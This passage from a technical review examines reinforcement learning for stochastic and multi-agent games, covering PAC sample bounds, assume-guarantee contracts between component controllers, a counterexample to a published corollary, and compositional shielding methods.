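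Asadi and colleagues get around this by assuming a known bound on the *expected conditional distance*. For each strategy of Min, Max plays the best reply, choosing the fastest if there are several. The expected conditional distance is the average number of steps to the target, counting only the runs that reach it, for the Min strategy that makes this average largest.

In one of their examples, Min chooses between letting Max win immediately with probability 0.8 and entering a loop in which Max wins with probability 0.001 at each step. The loop is worse for Min because Max eventually wins with probability 1. But Max wins only about 10% of the time within 100 steps, so a learner that always stopped after 100 steps would choose the loop for Min. The game's expected conditional distance is 1,001, which indicates that short episodes are misleading.

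Given a bound L on this distance and a permitted error η, the algorithms cut off each game after 2(L + 1)/η steps. They learn the last step first and work backwards, trying each action many times and keeping one that does nearly as well as the best. Each side runs its own algorithm and sees only the states where it has to move. Both sides explore by treating reaching an unexplored state as a success, which a hostile opponent would refuse to do.

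The number of samples is polynomial, but it grows with L^7 and 1/η^10, so halving the permitted error η multiplies it by about 1,000. A user who knows only the smallest transition probability, p, can bound the distance by (1/p)^n, where n is the number of states. When p is 1/2, this bound is 64 for six states and over a billion for 30.

The reduced parity game is a reachability game, and its sinks limit how long play can last, whatever the transition probabilities are. In the robots' game at ε = 0.1, the probability that play continues beyond 3,000 moves is below 0.05. If both robots cooperated in training, the algorithms of Asadi and colleagues could therefore give a PAC guarantee for the reduced game without a separate bound on the distance. But the number of samples would be enormous, because the seventh power of 3,000 alone is about 2 × 10^24. Extending the guarantee to the original parity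 game would also require knowing that ε is small enough, and how small it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

### When the model is known

If the model is available, some algorithms can compute an answer with a definite margin of error. The algorithm of Phalakarn and Hasuo keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state, starting from 0 and 1. Each round tightens the bounds or leaves them unchanged. Once the bounds for the starting state are close enough, the algorithm stops and returns their midpoint. Phalakarn and Hasuo prove that it always stops and that the result is within the chosen error. In their worked example with six states, the bounds meet after three rounds. They report no experiments, so it isn't clear how fast the method is on large games. Minimax-Q gives only a single estimate, without a bound on its error.

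Learning can still be useful when the model is known, because few tools can solve stochastic parity games. In *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) used Mungojerrie to learn a good starting strategy. They then computed a certificate that describes many other strategies with a guaranteed winning probability, which a robot can choose among while running. In a simulated hallway shared with a human, the learned strategy guaranteed a winning probability of about 0.86. The certificate let the robot choose gentler movements with the same guarantee, which reduced mechanical wear by 40%.

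Baier and colleagues do not treat the learned strategies as optimal. They analyse each one with a separate model checker, Storm, before building the certificate. They exclude learning time from their reported running times because it depends on settings they tuned by hand.

In some cases, they found that Mungojerrie's model checker was inconsistent with its learning algorithm, but they don't say which was wrong. Hahn and colleagues relied on Mungojerrie to verify their 14 games in 2020, so those results would be worth checking with an independent tool.

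## Several learners: assume-guarantee reinforcement learning

Planning for the worst case can also help when there is no adversary. The queue at a traffic light depends on the lights around it, but the light's controller may not see the other queues. Kazemi and colleagues train a separate controller for each component of such a network, with Min playing the role of its neighbours, and then combine the results into a guarantee for the whole network.

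A component's next state depends on its current state, its action, its neighbours' current states and chance. At every step, its controller observes the component's full state but only a *label* for each neighbour, which roughly describes that neighbour's state, such as "10 to 20 cars waiting". The controller may also have a coarse model that lists the moves a neighbour could make. Each component has its own goal, and a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads the component's labels to track progress towards it.

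These goals are narrower than omega-regular ones. A DFA accepts or rejects finite sequences, so a component must reach its goal in finitely many steps. A DFA can express "recharge five times" but not "recharge again and again, forever". Kazemi and colleagues leave goals like the second to future work.

If every controller could see every state, standard algorithms could find the best joint strategy in time polynomial in the number of joint states. But that number grows exponentially with the number of components. For example, sixteen rooms, each with ten possible temperatures, have 10^16 joint states.

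With only a partial view, finding the best strategies is much harder. Kazemi and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol that the problem is undecidable without a time limit, so no algorithm can solve every case. With a fixed number of steps it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in general. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) lists a related problem as undecidable too, that of deciding whether Max can reach a given winning probability in a two-player game where Max has only a partial view. This holds even for plain reachability or safety goals. Kazemi and colleagues therefore settle for a lower bound.

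### The local game

Take a network of two components. The learner for component 1 plays Max, and Min plays component 2. Each step goes as follows:

1. Min picks a label that component 2's automaton allows.
2. Max sees the label and picks an action.
3. Min picks any state of component 2 that has this label, and chance then picks component 1's next state.

Max wins once both automata have accepted. The *local value* is Max's probability of winning if both sides play as well as they can. With n + 1 steps left, it is

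min over labels, max over actions, min over states with that label, of the expected value with n steps left.

Suppose the label is "10 to 20 cars", and a light can give priority to either of two roads. Giving priority to the first road succeeds with probability 0.9 if the neighbour has 10 cars and 0.6 if it has 20. For the second road, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7. Max picks the second road, which guarantees at least 0.7. A controller that could see the exact number would pick the first road whenever the neighbour had 10 cars, and succeed with probability 0.9.

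Unless the coarse model rules it out, Min can also pick 10 cars at one step and 20 at the next, even if a real queue can't grow that fast. Without communication, Max doesn't see the label and has to allow for every state the neighbour could be in. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the resulting lower bound is no better than the one with labels.

### Multiplying the local values

The main theorem is that if each controller uses the strategy from its local game, the probability that both components succeed is at least the product of the two local values. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, both sides of the inequality are 1 if both automata have accepted and 0 otherwise.

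With one more step, the joint success probability is an average over the next states of both components. By the induction hypothesis, it is at least the average of the product of the two local values. Once the current states and actions are fixed, the two components move independently, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Each average is at least the local value with one more step, because that value is what the controller can guarantee against the worst label and state.

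Independence is essential here. If a single coin toss decided which of two robots got through a gate, each would succeed with probability 1/2. The product of these probabilities is 1/4, but the probability that both succeed is 0. A power cut that hits several traffic lights at once would also violate this assumption, unless the model includes the power supply in a component's state.

Kazemi and colleagues prove the theorem for two components and say that it extends easily to larger networks. But the bound weakens as the network grows. It is 0.85 for 16 components with local values of 0.99 each, and 0.63 for nine components with local values of 0.95 each. To guarantee 0.95 for 16 components, each would need a local value of about 0.997.

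### Simultaneous moves

The components of a network move at the same time, and the best strategy in a game with simultaneous moves may need randomness. Kazemi and colleagues want controllers that don't randomise, so they make the game turn-based by letting Min see Max's action before choosing its own.

In the game of matching pennies, each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and Max wins if the coins match. Max can guarantee a winning probability of 1/2 by tossing the coin. If Min sees Max's coin before choosing, Min can always choose the opposite side, so the value of the game falls from 1/2 to 0.

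The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose a robot has to choose between two aisles, a neighbour is in one of them, and the neighbour's label doesn't show which. Choosing at random gets the robot through half the time, wherever the neighbour is. In the turn-based game, Min always puts the neighbour in the aisle the robot chose, so the robot's local value and the bound for the whole network are both 0.

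Kazemi and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that the environment may learn how the controller works and exploit it. That is a good reason when the neighbour is a rival, but a weaker one for an ordinary neighbour, whose current state is already fixed when the controller acts.

### When promises depend on each other

Assume-guarantee reasoning can easily become circular. Suppose every traffic light is guaranteed to keep its queue short provided that the neighbouring queues are short. If all the queues are long, every guarantee still holds, but the network has failed. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives a more abstract example, in which two systems with no restrictions on their behaviour each guarantee the same property, provided that the other satisfies it. Both guarantees hold, but nothing ensures that either system satisfies the property.

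For safety goals, induction over time solves the problem. If all components start safe, and each stays safe for one more step whenever its neighbours are safe now, then none can be the first to fail. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* builds this into the contract by requiring the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

One of the examples in the assume-guarantee paper shows how well this can work. Sixteen rooms form a ring, and each should stay between 17 and 23 degrees. If a room has temperature T and its neighbours have temperatures L and R, its next temperature is

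T + 0.45 · (L + R − 2T) + 0.045 · (−1 − T) + 0.09 · (50 − T) · u,

where u is the heater setting, from 0 to 1. With u fixed at 0.35, a room whose own temperature and neighbours are all within the range will be between 17.2 and 22.8 degrees at the next step. By induction, all 16 rooms stay within the range forever if they start there, and no controller needs to know its neighbours' exact temperatures.

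The argument also works with probabilities. Min may only pick labels for which the neighbour's automaton has a move, so leaving out the moves for unsafe labels forces the neighbour to stay safe in component 1's game. The neighbour's own local value then includes the risk that the neighbour fails. Suppose each of two components stays safe for one more step with probability 0.999 if both have been safe so far. Over 100 steps, each local value is about 0.90 and the bound is about 0.82.

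### Goals without a deadline

Kazemi and colleagues also interpret the bound for goals that a component may reach at any time. For each component, they take the probability that the component meets its own goal given the worst run of its neighbour *that meets the neighbour's goal*. In Corollary 12, they claim that the best joint success probability is at least the product of these two probabilities. The claim remains in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2024.

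A small example, which is not in the paper, shows that the claim is false. Two components each reach their goal on the first step with probability 0.01, independently of each other. A component that misses this chance reaches its goal one step after the other does, or never if the other never does. Neither has any choice of action. Each component is certain to reach its goal if the other does, so both numbers are 1 and the corollary implies that both will certainly succeed. But both succeed only if at least one reaches its goal on the first step, which has probability 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199.

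Kazemi and colleagues start from a version of the claim with a limit of n steps and let n grow, but they make a mistake in removing the limit. Suppose we test a component against a fixed sequence of neighbour states. With a limit of n steps, the worst neighbour reaches its goal at the last step, too late to help. The component then succeeds with probability 0.01, which gives a correct bound of 0.0001 for every n. Without a limit there is no last step, and the bound becomes 1. If we instead read the two numbers as ordinary conditional probabilities, the claim already fails with a limit of two steps.

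The main theorem still holds, because it uses the local game, which doesn't require the neighbour to succeed. While the neighbour is still on its way, its automaton accepts the label "not there yet" and stays in the same state. Min can pick this label forever, so the local value is 0, and the bound is also 0, which is true but useless. The same happens with any goal that the neighbour can put off indefinitely. The proof offered for the interpretation doesn't account for this, because it assumes that Min can only pick runs that meet the neighbour's goal in the local game.

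One way to avoid a bound of zero is to put a deadline in the automaton, which forces the neighbour to finish in time. Another is to use a coarse model to show that the neighbour has to keep moving towards its goal. For systems without probabilities, McMillan published a rule in 1999 that allows circular reasoning even about things that must eventually happen. Any cycle of promises requires a proof that none of them can be the first to fail.

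### The experiments

Kazemi and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, using a laptop:

| Task | Goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents on a 4×3 grid | Swap places without colliding | 10 minutes |
| 16 rooms in a ring | Stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps, and be between 21 and 22 at least once | 10 minutes |
| Nine traffic lights | Never have more than 20 cars waiting at a light in 100 steps | 100 minutes |

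The agents on the grid learned to pass each other on opposite sides. One goes left, up three cells and right, while the other goes right, down three cells and left. Nothing in this task is random, so a pair of strategies either always works or never does. The contracts also assume that each agent knows the other's path, which is far more information than a label normally contains.

The rooms are all alike, so Kazemi and colleagues trained a controller once, in a group of three rooms, and used it in all 16. They used the symmetry of the traffic network in a similar way. The only information each light gets about a neighbour is whether it has fewer than 10 cars waiting, between 10 and 20, or more than 20. For both tasks, they used a version of minimax-Q with a neural network in place of the table of values, though the convergence theorem for minimax-Q covers only the version with a table.

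To measure success on these two tasks, Kazemi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each stage of training. Even 1,000 successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success probability was above about 0.997. More importantly, the simulations use neighbours that have learned the same strategy, while the theorem covers the worst neighbours the local game allows. Kazemi and colleagues don't state the product bound for any of the three tasks.

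For the rooms, the difference could be extreme. Suppose a room's two neighbours each meet their goal by rising to 21 degrees once, at different times, and otherwise stay at 17. By the temperature equation above, the room between them can then never get warmer than 20.96 degrees after the start, even at full heat, so it fails unless it started between 21 and 22. The worst-case guarantee is therefore 0 unless the coarse model rules out such neighbours. In a simulation, the rooms can warm up together, and all of them may succeed.

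Kazemi and colleagues also compared their method with *independent Q-learning*, in which each component learns by ordinary Q-learning and treats the others as part of its environment. This is difficult because the others are learning too, so the environment keeps changing. The paper plots the results of both methods for rooms that don't communicate, but gives no figure for the difference in its text.

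### Later compositional methods

One way to avoid circular promises is to put the components in order, so that each relies only on those before it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) does this for *shields*, filters that stop a learner from taking unsafe actions. Building a separate shield for each agent cut the computation time from hours to seconds.

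But some agents need to rely on each other's promises. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by checking all the promises together. They start with every state of the system and repeatedly remove those where the agents can't be sure of staying within the remaining set. If the starting state remains at the end, the agents can safely rely on the promises.

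Their method can also find good behaviour that worst-case reasoning rules out. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) gives the team the highest reward. An agent that must stay safe whatever the other does can only choose 0. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1. The method covers only safety goals, and checking the promises requires a model of which transitions are possible.

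In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026), the team works on one subtask at a time, and agents not working on it stay out of the way. Each contract sets a time limit and a required success probability, so no agent can delay forever. In tests on three cooperative tasks, with five training runs each, the final teams always succeeded, though episodes were sometimes longer than with other methods because the agents took turns. Klukas and Neary estimate success probabilities from simulations and note that these estimates are not certified lower bounds. They also argue that, to their knowledge, earlier reinforcement learning methods lack the full structure of contract theory, which allows one component to replace another that meets the same contract.

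For systems whose model is known, Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, give assume-guarantee rules that cover omega-regular goals and allow for uncertain transition probabilities. Some of the rules are circular. Their assumptions can include probabilities, as in this example of a message passing through a network:

- The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1.
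- If so, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If so, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7.

The message therefore arrives with probability at least 0.7. Multiplying the three probabilities is unnecessary because each promise already allows for failures earlier in the chain. Mertens and colleagues verify systems rather than train controllers, so their rules don't directly extend the learning method to omega-regular goals.
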